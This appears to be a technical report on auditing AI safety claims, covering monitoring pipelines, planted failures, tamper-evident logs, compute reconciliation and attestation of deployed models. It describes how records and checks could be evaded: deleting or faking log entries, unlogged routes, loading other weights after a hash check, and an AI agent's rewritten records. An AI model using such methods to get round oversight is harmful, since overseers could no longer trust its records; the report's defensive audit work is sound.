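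*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* proposes 16 additional properties for checks on AI systems. Here they are, grouped by purpose and filled in for claim 2:

| Purpose | Properties | Possible entries for claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, target type | Share of sessions with a score; equal to; 100%; system |
| When and how | Lifecycle phase, evaluation method, evaluation window | Monitoring; automated; periodic |
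| How serious a failure is | Severity, enforcement mode | High; send a warning |
| Why the check exists | Links to the risk, its treatment, the objective and the policy | Unscreened routes; gateway rule; prevention of cyber misuse; safety framework |
| Why the limit is defensible | Threshold justification, risk acceptance criteria, record of stakeholder consultation | An attacker could reuse any gap; no unscreened sessions accepted; minutes of a meeting with the auditor |

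The last group is especially useful to an auditor because the developer must justify the number as well as meet it. The 16 properties describe a check rather than a particular run, so the results still have to include details such as which servers reported. Software ignores any property it doesn't recognise, which keeps older tools working, but an older tool could run a check without applying the property that makes a failure halt a release.

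The proposed system has three layers. The policy layer holds the checks in files that the developer stores alongside its code. The evidence layer runs seven probes during training to record details such as the software components, the hardware, and fingerprints of the data and the model's weights. The enforcement layer runs the checks, and when one fails, it opens an entry for the risk and a task for the repair.

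One test applied five checks to a public German dataset of 1,000 credit records. A check on age failed because the ratio of favourable outcome rates between age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The gender check passed with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. But the paper also gives rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, which produce a ratio of 0.787 and would fail the check. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. An auditor who received only the word "pass" could not have noticed it, so records should include the underlying counts.

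The other test applied the same tool to a downloaded model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The tool produced 37 results across groups of patients without requiring changes to the model's code.

Neither test involved a language model, and the proposal excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones. It also leaves monitoring after release to a separate system that the paper describes only as hypothetical. Claim 2 is about a live service, so it depends on this monitoring, which nobody has tested. The lead author founded the company that develops the tool, but the tool is open source, which makes it easier for others to check.

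### FedRAMP 20x as a precedent

FedRAMP, the US programme that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, already asks providers for automated evidence. Under its older process, a provider describes its controls in a security plan and an independent assessor audits them. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that such plans often run to 800 pages or more. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched an alternative, 20x, which replaces much of the prose with measurements.

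Providers in FedRAMP 20x must show that they achieve a set of outcomes called Key Security Indicators. The outcomes in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include real-time inventories that software generates from authoritative sources, and automated management of settings with checks for drift. A preview of the 2026 rules cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), but more than 150 other rules also apply.

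A Key Security Indicator is more like a claim than an indicator. FedRAMP states the outcome, and the provider chooses how to measure it. FedRAMP's guide for providers, *Key Security Indicators*, sets no specific numbers in most cases. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the measurement suits the outcome, much as an auditor using the ETSI procedure has to judge the developer's metrics.

During FedRAMP's second pilot phase, *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check machine-based resources, such as servers and their settings, at least every seven days at the lower of two security levels and every three days at the higher. Providers had to check other resources, such as staff procedures, at least every three months. The 2026 rules moved the machine checks into a separate set of rules on vulnerabilities, so the pilot's intervals may no longer apply. Even three days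 would be far too long for claim 2, which needs an hourly check.

The rules FedRAMP (2026) launched in June sort services into four classes, A to D. Class C providers need at least two automated methods of checking each indicator and six months of past results. Class D providers need four methods and 18 months of results. A long history makes it harder to fix a control just before an assessment and let it lapse afterwards. Applicants in every class must also submit a package that they have checked within the previous seven days. A frontier developer could adopt the same limit for the evidence it presents at a release gate.

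FedRAMP is weaker support for OSCAL than *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* suggests. The paper states that FedRAMP requires OSCAL for all authorizations, but the 2026 rules call for files that fit FedRAMP's own, lighter schemas. Banse and colleagues also found that OSCAL had not caught on widely, especially in Europe.

### What FedRAMP's assessors examine

Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors verify that a control is in place as the provider described it and separately validate that it works. With a firewall, they check that the blocking rules exist and then that the rules actually block traffic. They can't rely on documents and screenshots alone and have to examine the controls themselves, including code where appropriate. For claim 2, an auditor would verify that the gateway's settings send every session to the classifier, then validate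 the control by opening some sessions and looking for their scores.

They also have to examine how the provider produced its results. FedRAMP warns that a green status can hide missing accounts, an incomplete inventory or a manual step that nobody carried out. It asks assessors to trace important results from the original data to the final report, including the code, the human decisions and the definition of failure. They must also check that the report preserves the result and its context. In the example, a dashboard that rounds to whole numbers would display 99.98% as 100% and make a fail look like a pass.

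A failing result may come from a real weakness, as it did with the gateway, or from a faulty measurement. The provider has to fix either one, since the pilot rules treated a failure of the checking process as a vulnerability too.

The provider then puts its own account and the assessor's findings in one document. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires this document in human-readable and machine-readable form. The provider can respond to the findings but may not change their substance. Assessors can give advice during the work, but they should not design a provider's solution and then certify it. In the pilot, they also could not recommend approval or rejection, because FedRAMP made that decision. A similar rule for frontier AI would stop a developer from presenting its auditor as having approved a release.

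### The 2025 pilot

Teuscher led several submissions in the first pilot phase, which had seven indicators with 51 parts. One or two full-time engineers handled the process and the pilot submission, with help from AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. Much of the evidence, such as files describing the deployed infrastructure, already existed in the company's development systems. Early design decisions saved work later. For instance, the team found a way to run a security scanner without managing an operating system, which removed a whole set of checks.

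Teuscher concluded that 20x reduces the time and cost of authorization, but the report contains no measured comparison with the older process. The company had already passed other audits, and the pilot favoured services with a simple cloud design. Not everything was automated, either. FedRAMP aimed for automated checks on more than 80% of requirements, and the second pilot phase required them for at least 70% of indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

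Teuscher also advises companies to aim for an accurate picture of risk rather than a perfect score, so a partial result on an indicator need not count as failure. This encourages honest reporting, and agencies can weigh the risk before they use a service. The advice suits claim 2 less well, because that claim has a threshold of 100% and any partial result falls short of it.

### Testing the pipeline

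An auditor can test a monitoring system by deliberately causing a failure it should detect. For claim 2, the auditor could ask an engineer to exempt one test account from the classifier and then open 20 harmless sessions from that account. The next hourly report should show "fail" and list exactly those 20 sessions. Real sessions test the gateway and collectors as well as the matching script. Adding 20 false entries to the session list would be simpler but would test only the script. The monitoring team shouldn't know the hour in advance. The auditor should keep a sealed list of the planted sessions so that nobody later mistakes them for a real breach.

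A planted failure can't reveal a route the auditor doesn't know about. To find one, the auditor needs a list of servers and services that doesn't come from the monitoring system. The cloud provider's bill is a good source because it should include every machine the developer rents. Contracts may also reveal partners with their own connection to the model. The auditor can also compare session totals. If the machines that run the model handled 340,000 external sessions in a day and the gateway listed 330,000, then 10,000 sessions arrived by another route or the counts are wrong.

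The next test is to switch off one of the 12 gateway collectors. The report should change to inconclusive and list the missing server. A badly designed script would match the remaining sessions, about 12,750 an hour, and still report a pass. The auditor should then switch off all the collectors, because some scripts report zero failures, and therefore a pass, when there are no sessions to match. After the collectors restart, the status should stay inconclusive until new evidence arrives.

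FedRAMP also expects assessors to test whether checks run as often as the provider says and give the same result from the same facts. For claim 2, the auditor can rerun script 1.8 on the stored data for 12 May. If the count is now 13,912 scores instead of 13,909, someone has changed the data or the script, or some scores reached the log late. Late scores are harmless in themselves, but the auditor needs to know about them because they would make the original report unreliable.

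These tests need repeating after any significant change to the pipeline. Otherwise, a new gateway server could start taking traffic without a collector, and that traffic would be missing from every later report.

### Who audits the audit tool?

Brown points out that an automated check of the monitoring would itself need checking, and that this could go on forever. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists oversight of automated audit systems among the requirements of continuous auditing, along with heavy initial investment and specialist staff.

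One remedy is to measure the same thing in several ways, as FedRAMP requires in its upper classes. Suppose each of two methods misses 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if both read the same incomplete session list, they miss the same failures, and the second adds almost nothing. For claim 2, the matching script could be checked against a count from the machines that run the model, because that count doesn't depend on the gateway.

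Lupo and colleagues take another approach and assess the audit tool continuously. They worked with RepoAudit, which uses a language model to find bugs and can influence whether a company accepts a change to its code. The model's supplier could replace the model without changing its name, so last month's test results may be for a different tool. Their software counts test results only from the model and configuration in use. When they switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the software stopped counting the earlier model's results.

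They accumulated 80 runs of RepoAudit and measured how fast their software updated its verdict. After a policy change, the update took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one setting and 1.62 seconds for 1,000, within their limit of five seconds. The experiment didn't test how well RepoAudit finds bugs, so a fast verdict could still rest on weak evidence. The software's more promising feature is that its rules for combining results stay fixed when the model changes. A person can read and test a fixed calculation far more easily than a language model, so the regress of checks can end there.

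Planted failures help because the auditor knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to trust any part of the pipeline. But they cover only the failures that someone thought to plant, so a person still has to make the final judgement, as Brown argues. FedRAMP requires an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year in Classes B to D. The regress is less worrying than it appears, because the person making the final judgement has to decide whether the tests of the pipeline were good enough, rather than recheck a million entries.

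### Access to confidential records

These tests require records that a developer has good reason to protect. Session logs can contain private conversations, and the classifier's settings would help an attacker evade it. Gomez and colleagues observe that access to technical information improves an audit but increases security risk. They list tiered access, clean rooms and limits on the duration and rate of access as ways to manage that risk.

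Tiered access lets people see only what their task requires. In the example, the whole audit team could see the hourly reports, while only two named members could see session numbers and classifier settings. Those two might read conversations only when a claim depends on the content. Claim 4 sometimes would depend on it, because timestamps can't show that reviewers read the cases they closed.

In a clean room, the auditor works with sensitive records on an isolated system and takes out only approved notes. This makes leaks less likely, but the developer may control both the system and which notes are approved. The auditor should therefore bring its own test scripts where possible, and the contract should bar the developer from blocking a finding just because it is unfavourable.

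Testing Claim 2 rarely requires anyone to read a conversation. The auditor can run a query on the developer's system and receive only the result, such as 13,912 sessions, 13,909 scores and the ID numbers of the three exceptions. METR's staff at Anthropic, for instance, cannot see customer data, but they could use queries like this to test claims about it. The auditor has to know what code ran and whether it searched all the data. Planted sessions can help establish this. The developer also has to limit very narrow queries, since a count for one user over one minute can reveal what that person did. These limits make exceptions harder to investigate, so the agreement should specify when the auditor may see more.

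Banse and colleagues are exploring a way for a provider to commit to its evidence without disclosing it. The program that collects the evidence computes a fingerprint of each item, signs the fingerprint and sends it to a separate component for recording. If the auditor later gains access to the item, the fingerprint shows whether the item has changed. Until then, the auditor knows that the item exists but not whether it supports the claim.

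Under the most restrictive arrangement, only the company's internal auditors, or even just their head, can see the sensitive records. Gomez and colleagues suggest that outside specialists could rely on validated answers and structured checklists instead. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which rested mainly on responses to detailed assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. Such a review can expose gaps in a developer's reasoning, but outsiders who can't inspect the records or plant a failure have to trust that the pipeline works.

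## Detecting altered or missing records

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case wants to hide the three unscreened sessions of 12 May. An engineer could delete them from the stored session list a week later. The classifier's log could contain made-up scores for them from the start. Or the gateway could have left them off the list, leaving 13,909 sessions, each with a score. The hourly figure would be 100% in all three cases, but the auditor would need a different test to detect each method.

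Deleting sessions after they are logged damages the log's integrity, meaning the log no longer matches what the software first wrote. Made-up scores make the log untrue, and sessions that were never recorded make it incomplete. Financial auditing standards similarly separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event), as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes. Digital signatures and hashes help with integrity, but much less with truth or completeness.

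### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length code, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a code. The fingerprints of models and scripts in the earlier examples are hashes.

Hashing each log entry separately wouldn't expose a deletion, because the remaining entries would still match their own hashes. A hash chain solves this by linking the entries. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on:

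hash *i* = H(hash *i* − 1, entry *i*)

If somebody alters entry 5,000 in a hash chain of 13,912 entries, the hash of that entry and every later hash will change. An auditor who noted the last hash on 12 May can recompute the chain in June and check whether it still produces that hash.

An auditor can detect tampering by comparing a log with a hash only if the person who alters the log can't also replace the hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a tool for biosecurity screening of genome designs, acknowledges that its audit log has this limit. Anyone with administrative control could rewrite the log from a chosen point and recompute the hash chain. The chain would still catch accidental corruption and tampering by people with fewer privileges.

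Cutting entries off the end of a log is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid hash chain. The auditor therefore needs both the number of entries and the last hash from a source the developer can't edit.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are unwieldy for large logs. To prove that one session belongs to a month's log of 10 million, the developer would have to supply something for every later entry. That is 5 million entries on average, or 160 megabytes even if a 32-byte hash stands in for each entry. A Merkle tree needs far less. With eight entries, the software builds one as follows:

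1. It hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8.
2. It hashes these in pairs, giving h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It pairs the results again, giving h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, which depends on every entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the developer sends the entry with h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 is in the log and unaltered.

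The proof takes three hashes for a log of eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 10 million entries therefore takes about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) report that their prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

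A consistency proof shows that the developer has only added entries to a log. Suppose the auditor noted the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the developer sends h5678, and the auditor hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log sizes can take more hashes because the old log may end partway through a branch. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit that works out to 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, for 10 million entries. If an engineer deleted the three sessions after the auditor noted the root, the developer could not produce a valid proof.

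These proofs detect tampering but don't prevent it. A developer can still destroy its log, so another party should hold a copy of any records essential to the safety case.

### Lodging the root with an outsider

A developer that holds the only copy of the root can edit the log, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain still requires everyone to trust the operator. The developer should therefore send the root and the number of entries to an outsider on a fixed schedule. Until the next delivery, someone could still change newer entries without detection. With hourly deliveries, an engineer could rewrite up to an hour of entries, or about 14,000 sessions.

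Someone also has to check the roots after they arrive. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it undetected, however good the data structure is.

The cloud provider could serve as an outside check on the records. AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging activity in a cloud account, already protects its logs with hashes. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that this requires trusting AWS, which doesn't help if AWS is a party to the dispute.

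Certificate Transparency has solved a similar problem for the web. A website's certificate links its domain to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless authority might issue one for a bank's domain to a criminal. Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes how public logs help expose such certificates. The authority submits a preliminary certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require two or more timestamps, depending on the certificate's lifetime. Monitors, which anyone can run, fetch new entries and check that no earlier ones have been changed or removed. A bank that subscribes to a monitor learns of any certificate for its domain and can get a fraudulent one revoked.

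A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to the auditor and another to a regulator, and each version would pass its own proofs. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer systems address this problem with witnesses, outside parties who countersign roots. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a root only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. If the auditor and the regulator both require signatures from most of the same group of witnesses, the developer can't show them different histories unless some witnesses cheat. According to the post, there are 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but the same team is behind all of them, which makes them less independent than their number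 suggests.

Witnesses don't judge whether the log entries are legitimate and don't need to see them. In an example from *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for witness signatures, the signed text contains little more than the log's name, the number of entries and the root. A developer could therefore have its session log witnessed without disclosing any conversations, though the count would reveal how busy the service is.

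### False entries in an intact log

A log can preserve an entry that was false when it was written. Suppose a fault makes the classifier give every session a danger score of 0.1, regardless of what the user wrote. The score for claim 2 stays at 100% because every session still has a danger score, and the root and every inclusion proof are valid. If an intruder takes over the logging machine, hashes can protect earlier entries, but the intruder can write any new entries they like.

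The auditor needs a separate measurement of the same event to find out whether an entry is true. Zhao gives an invented example of a firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment in advance. For one email, the agent's log refers to an approval, the authorization server holds that approval, and the mail gateway's own hash of the attachment matches the approved file. Three systems wrote these records separately, so a false entry in one would probably conflict with the others.

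For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its chat window, and the server's log has no approval. The agent's log may be intact, and someone may have clicked "confirm", but the email still broke the policy. This finding depends on the server's log being complete, since an approval could have been given and its record lost.

In the hypothetical safety case, the auditor could draw stored sessions at random and run the same version of the classifier on them, with the same settings, on a separate machine. This would immediately reveal a stuck score. But if the stored text is false, both machines would process the same false text and produce the same score. Planted sessions avoid this problem because the auditor knows what they contained. Hardware attestation could also prove which software was running, but not that it measured correctly.

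For claim 4, the auditor could ask a second reviewer to judge a sample of closed cases without seeing the first decision. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the original reviewers had closed cases without reading them properly.

*Hearsay* (2026) proposes using a process outside an AI agent's harness to log every request to the model and every reply in a separate ledger. Software then compares this ledger with the harness's own record. Items that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the harness's record, while items that appear only in the harness's record were invented or rewritten. The ledger shows what the agent wrote, but not whether it was true. If an agent reports that it ran a test, the auditor still needs evidence from the machine where the test should have run.

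### Sequence numbers and independent counts

A log can have a valid root even if the three sessions were never recorded in it. The simplest safeguard is to number the sessions. If the list jumps from session 8,411 to session 8,413, one is missing. The gateway has to assign the number as soon as the session opens, because a session that disappears before it has a number leaves no gap. The auditor also needs to know the last number issued, and each of the 12 gateway servers needs its own series that continues after a restart. Even then, sessions that bypass the gateway never get a number.

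To find those, the auditor has to compare the log with counts from elsewhere.

| Source | Who keeps it | What it can expose | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Finance staff; customers have their own invoices | Paid use that is missing from the log | Free users and staff generate no invoices |
| Network traffic | The hosting or network provider | Connections through an unlisted route | One session may use several connections |
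| Compute accounting | The cloud provider, or staff who run the data centre | Large workloads with no matching log entries | Too coarse to find a few sessions |

Equal totals can hide missing records, because 100 missing sessions and 100 duplicates cancel out. Where both sources use the same session identifiers, the auditor should match the records one by one, checking each source for sessions missing from the other.

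Compute accounting compares all the chip time the developer had with all the work in its logs. Suppose the developer rents 1,000 AI chips for May, so the bill covers 744,000 chip-hours. The logs attribute 600,000 to 10 million public sessions (0.06 per session), 90,000 to internal jobs, and 30,000 to maintenance and idle time. The remaining 24,000 chip-hours are only 3.2% of the bill and might be measurement error, but they could also have served another 400,000 sessions.

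The method is better at finding large training runs. Illinois's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, more than 90 times the whole May bill. That is far too large to fit within a 3% discrepancy, but a developer could conceal the data centre where the run took place. The auditor therefore needs every cloud contract, as well as electricity and purchase records for any chips the developer owns. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the non-public information that auditors should receive.

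### Sampling for missing events

Software can easily match millions of session numbers. When each comparison takes staff time or another company's help, the auditor can check a random sample instead. The auditor has to draw the sample from the independent source and look for each event in the developer's log, because a sample drawn from the log might uncover invented entries but could not uncover missing ones.

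Let *p* be the share of events that are missing from the log. A randomly chosen event is in the log with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* events are all in it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, this probability can be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

By the formula, the auditor needs to sample 299 events if 1% are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are missing. The sample size is roughly 3 divided by *p*, the fraction of events missing. The size of the log hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

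A clean sample of 299 is good evidence that less than 1% of the log is missing. But 1% of the traffic in the example is 100,000 sessions a month, and claim 2 allows no missing sessions, so sampling can refute the claim but can't confirm it. Sampling is better at detecting careless logging than the deliberate removal of a handful of incriminating sessions.

The developer must also submit the root before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, it could see which events were sampled and add any missing entries. The developer can then provide an inclusion proof for each sampled event. The hashes in the proofs for 299 events total about 230 kilobytes.

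The calculation assumes that the comparison source is complete. If a partner's sessions bypass both the gateway and the billing system, no sample of invoices will include them, and all 299 sampled invoices could still match. Checking more sources reduces this risk, but Zhao concedes that no set of records can show that nothing bypassed every recorded path. Zhao would count a claim about all of an agent's actions as contradicted after one proven violation, and as supported only if an independent record shows that the log captured every action. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable, which corresponds to the inconclusive status in the hourly reports.

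A developer can also make unlogged events less likely. Laurie and colleagues expect certificate authorities to log all certificates if browsers reject unlogged ones. In the example, the machines that run the model could similarly reject any session without a signed receipt from the classifier's log. That would have prevented the gap on 12 May, but the service would go offline whenever the classifier restarts.

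### Current use and proposals

*Right to History* (2026) says that Certificate Transparency already protects billions of certificates. Witnesses have monitored newer logs for Android and the Go programming language. In those logs, according to Filippo Valsorda, the organisation that produces the entries also runs the log, as an AI developer would. He adds that the newer logs have stronger protection against conflicting versions than Certificate Transparency does.

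Most methods for detecting altered or missing records of AI systems are still proposals. *Right to History* said in February 2026 that nobody had applied transparency logs to AI agents' actions at the operating-system level. Several designs followed that year, including *Hearsay* and *NovaFabric* (2026), the latter of which seals the record of an agent's run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle tree. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes hashing all the evidence behind a release decision and issuing a signed certificate that regulators could revoke. None of these designs is specific to the session logs of a frontier developer with millions of users.

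The law doesn't yet fill the gap. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A draft internet standard for AI agents would require systems that follow it to keep tamper-evident audit records, but the draft isn't legally binding.

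There appears to be no public account of a frontier developer depositing the roots of its session logs with an outside party or letting an auditor reconcile its compute accounts. Depositing the roots should be easier, since it requires sending a few lines of text an hour and can be done with existing software. Reconciling compute accounts requires agreed rules for dividing shared chips among workloads, as well as access to bills and contracts that developers usually keep confidential.

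## Confirming that the deployed model is the one assessed

In the hypothetical safety case, the evidence for claim 5, the inability claim, is a test that evaluators ran before release. The test result applies to the service only if the service runs the model they tested. Claim 1 covers this link through a comparison of the hash of the weights on each serving machine with that of the assessed model.

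### What has to match

The weights are one of six components that determine what a user can get from the service.

| Component | Example of a change | Does the hash of the weights change? | What the auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | Yes | Hash of the weight files |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation) | Someone deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests | No | Hash of the text |
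| Classifiers | The blocking threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | No | Hashes of the classifier and its settings |
| Tools | The model gains the ability to run code | No | List of tools and permissions |
| Routing | Requests at busy hours go to a smaller model | No, on the machines that still run the assessed model | Routing rules, and the model logged for each session |
| Inference settings | The model may reason ten times as long before it answers | No | Hash of the settings file |

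*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. Also in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the altered prompts, and probably not the infrastructure bugs either.

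*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of a trained model, an agent and a workload. An agent's identity also depends on its prompt and tools, and a workload is one running copy. Two services with the same weights share a model identity even if they behave differently. Claim 1 should therefore cover the whole configuration.

The hash can also change when the model's behaviour hardly does. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster, and this changes the hash. The hash can also differ if the evaluators tested a modified copy. Switching off the classifier for the test of claim 5 leaves the weights the same as in the public service, but retraining the model to stop refusing requests changes them, and the developer then has to explain in the safety case how the two versions are related.

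### Signed hashes

The simplest method needs the files the evaluators used and a signing key that the developer doesn't hold. It has four steps:

1. The evaluators hash the weights, system prompt, classifier and settings that they load for their tests.
2. They list the hashes in a file called a manifest and sign it.
3. Each serving machine hashes its own files before it starts the model, and stops if any of them differs from the manifest.
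4. The machine sends the auditor a signed report of the comparison.

The output is a match or mismatch for each component. The manifest can list the tools, but routing needs a separate check because correct routing rules don't show where a request actually went.

Hashing the weights takes little time. A machine that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would take a little over eight minutes to hash a terabyte of weights, and it needs to do so only when it loads them.

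To rely on signed hashes, the auditor has to trust the software on the serving machine. An intruder who controls that software could make it hash the approved files and then load others. An engineer might also load an adapter or change the model in memory after the check. An hourly report that repeats the start-up result would miss both changes, so the auditor should ask what the machine measures each hour. Signed hashes are good at catching honest mistakes, such as the release of last month's version, but not deliberate deception by a developer or intruder.

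### Attestation from a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. It encrypts its memory, and even the machine's administrator can't normally read or alter what runs inside. A secure chip measures the software that the enclave loads and signs the measurements with a key nobody can extract, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor compares the measurements with those of approved software and checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key.

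Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a safety test with the model that later serves users. Their protocol has three stages:

1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer sends an encrypted model to an enclave, which quantizes it, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.
2. Audit. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the overall score to the hashes of the model and the test. The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights.
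3. Use. A new enclave fetches the earlier attestations and loads the developer's model. If the model's hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with an attestation that ties it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model quantized to 4 bits, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, including a few attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

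| Measure | Enclave, 4-bit model | Graphics processor (GPU), 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much per token. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost gap between the GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubles the cost, so most of the overhead comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that running the model on GPUs that support enclaves would cost about five times as much as normal GPU use, but they hadn't built such a version. They also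 noted in 2025 that this support didn't extend to several GPUs working together, which large models need.

The preparation stage lets a developer audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. This is a weakness for claim 5, because the attestation proves only that one model came from the other, not that they are equally capable. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, a gap that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its lower precision and shorter context. The full model might therefore succeed at an attack task that the compressed one fails.

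The auditor also has to trust the hardware vendor and the enclave's design. Researchers have attacked enclaves through information leaks, malicious interrupts and manipulated memory addresses, so an auditor should reject attestations from enclave versions with known flaws. Running the audit on hardware from several vendors makes a false result harder to produce, but one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights. Attestations also cover only the machines that supply them, so a developer could run an attested service for the auditor and an unattested one for most customers.

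### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, which here are the weights. The auditor needs no trust in the chip vendor or in the developer's machines. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main building blocks, which fit together as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without disclosing them.
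2. For a particular answer, the developer's software rewrites the model's calculation as equations over whole numbers and records every intermediate value.
3. A procedure called sumcheck proves the matrix multiplications. It reduces a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the auditor's software sends a random challenge, and a false total would almost certainly lead to a wrong reply.
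4. Operations that aren't simple sums use a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the software proves that every pair it used is in the table.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

In these reported figures, checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, while producing it takes much longer. The figures come from different hardware and settings, so they indicate only the rough scale.

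| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per token |
| A vendor's system, not peer-reviewed | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second |

Reported times for zkLLM vary widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds (about 6.5 minutes) on a model with 7 billion weights. Xia and colleagues timed it on one layer of a model that size with a 2,048-token prompt, which implies about 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers.

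Some published time estimates are too high. *DiFR* (2025) cites a calculation that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would need 23 days for commitments and 18 for proofs. This calculation assumes that all the work is repeated for every token. According to Xia and colleagues, a developer can reuse the commitment to fixed weights, and newer systems prove a whole answer at once. At DeepProve's best rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 23 minutes, though for a model about 50 times smaller.

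If the vendor's figure holds up, its system is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large, though with a newer GPU. Until someone reproduces that figure, the largest model with a peer-reviewed result, among the results Xia and colleagues list for answering prompts, has 13 billion weights. Frontier models are probably much larger, though developers seldom publish their sizes.

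Related proofs cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token challenge. That time covers selected operations in a check on training, and the check doesn't show which model answered a customer.

A valid proof may not show that the deployed model is the one assessed. In the version of the zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues modified for their tests, the proof wasn't tied to the values of the weights, so somebody could alter the weights and the proof would still pass. They also cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size and architecture but chooses weights that make it behave like a far smaller one, and the proof is still valid. This attack fails against claim 1 if evaluators tested the exact weights behind the commitment, so the auditor has to confirm separately that they did. Proof systems also usually need a whole-number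 version of the model, which may give slightly different answers from the one customers use.

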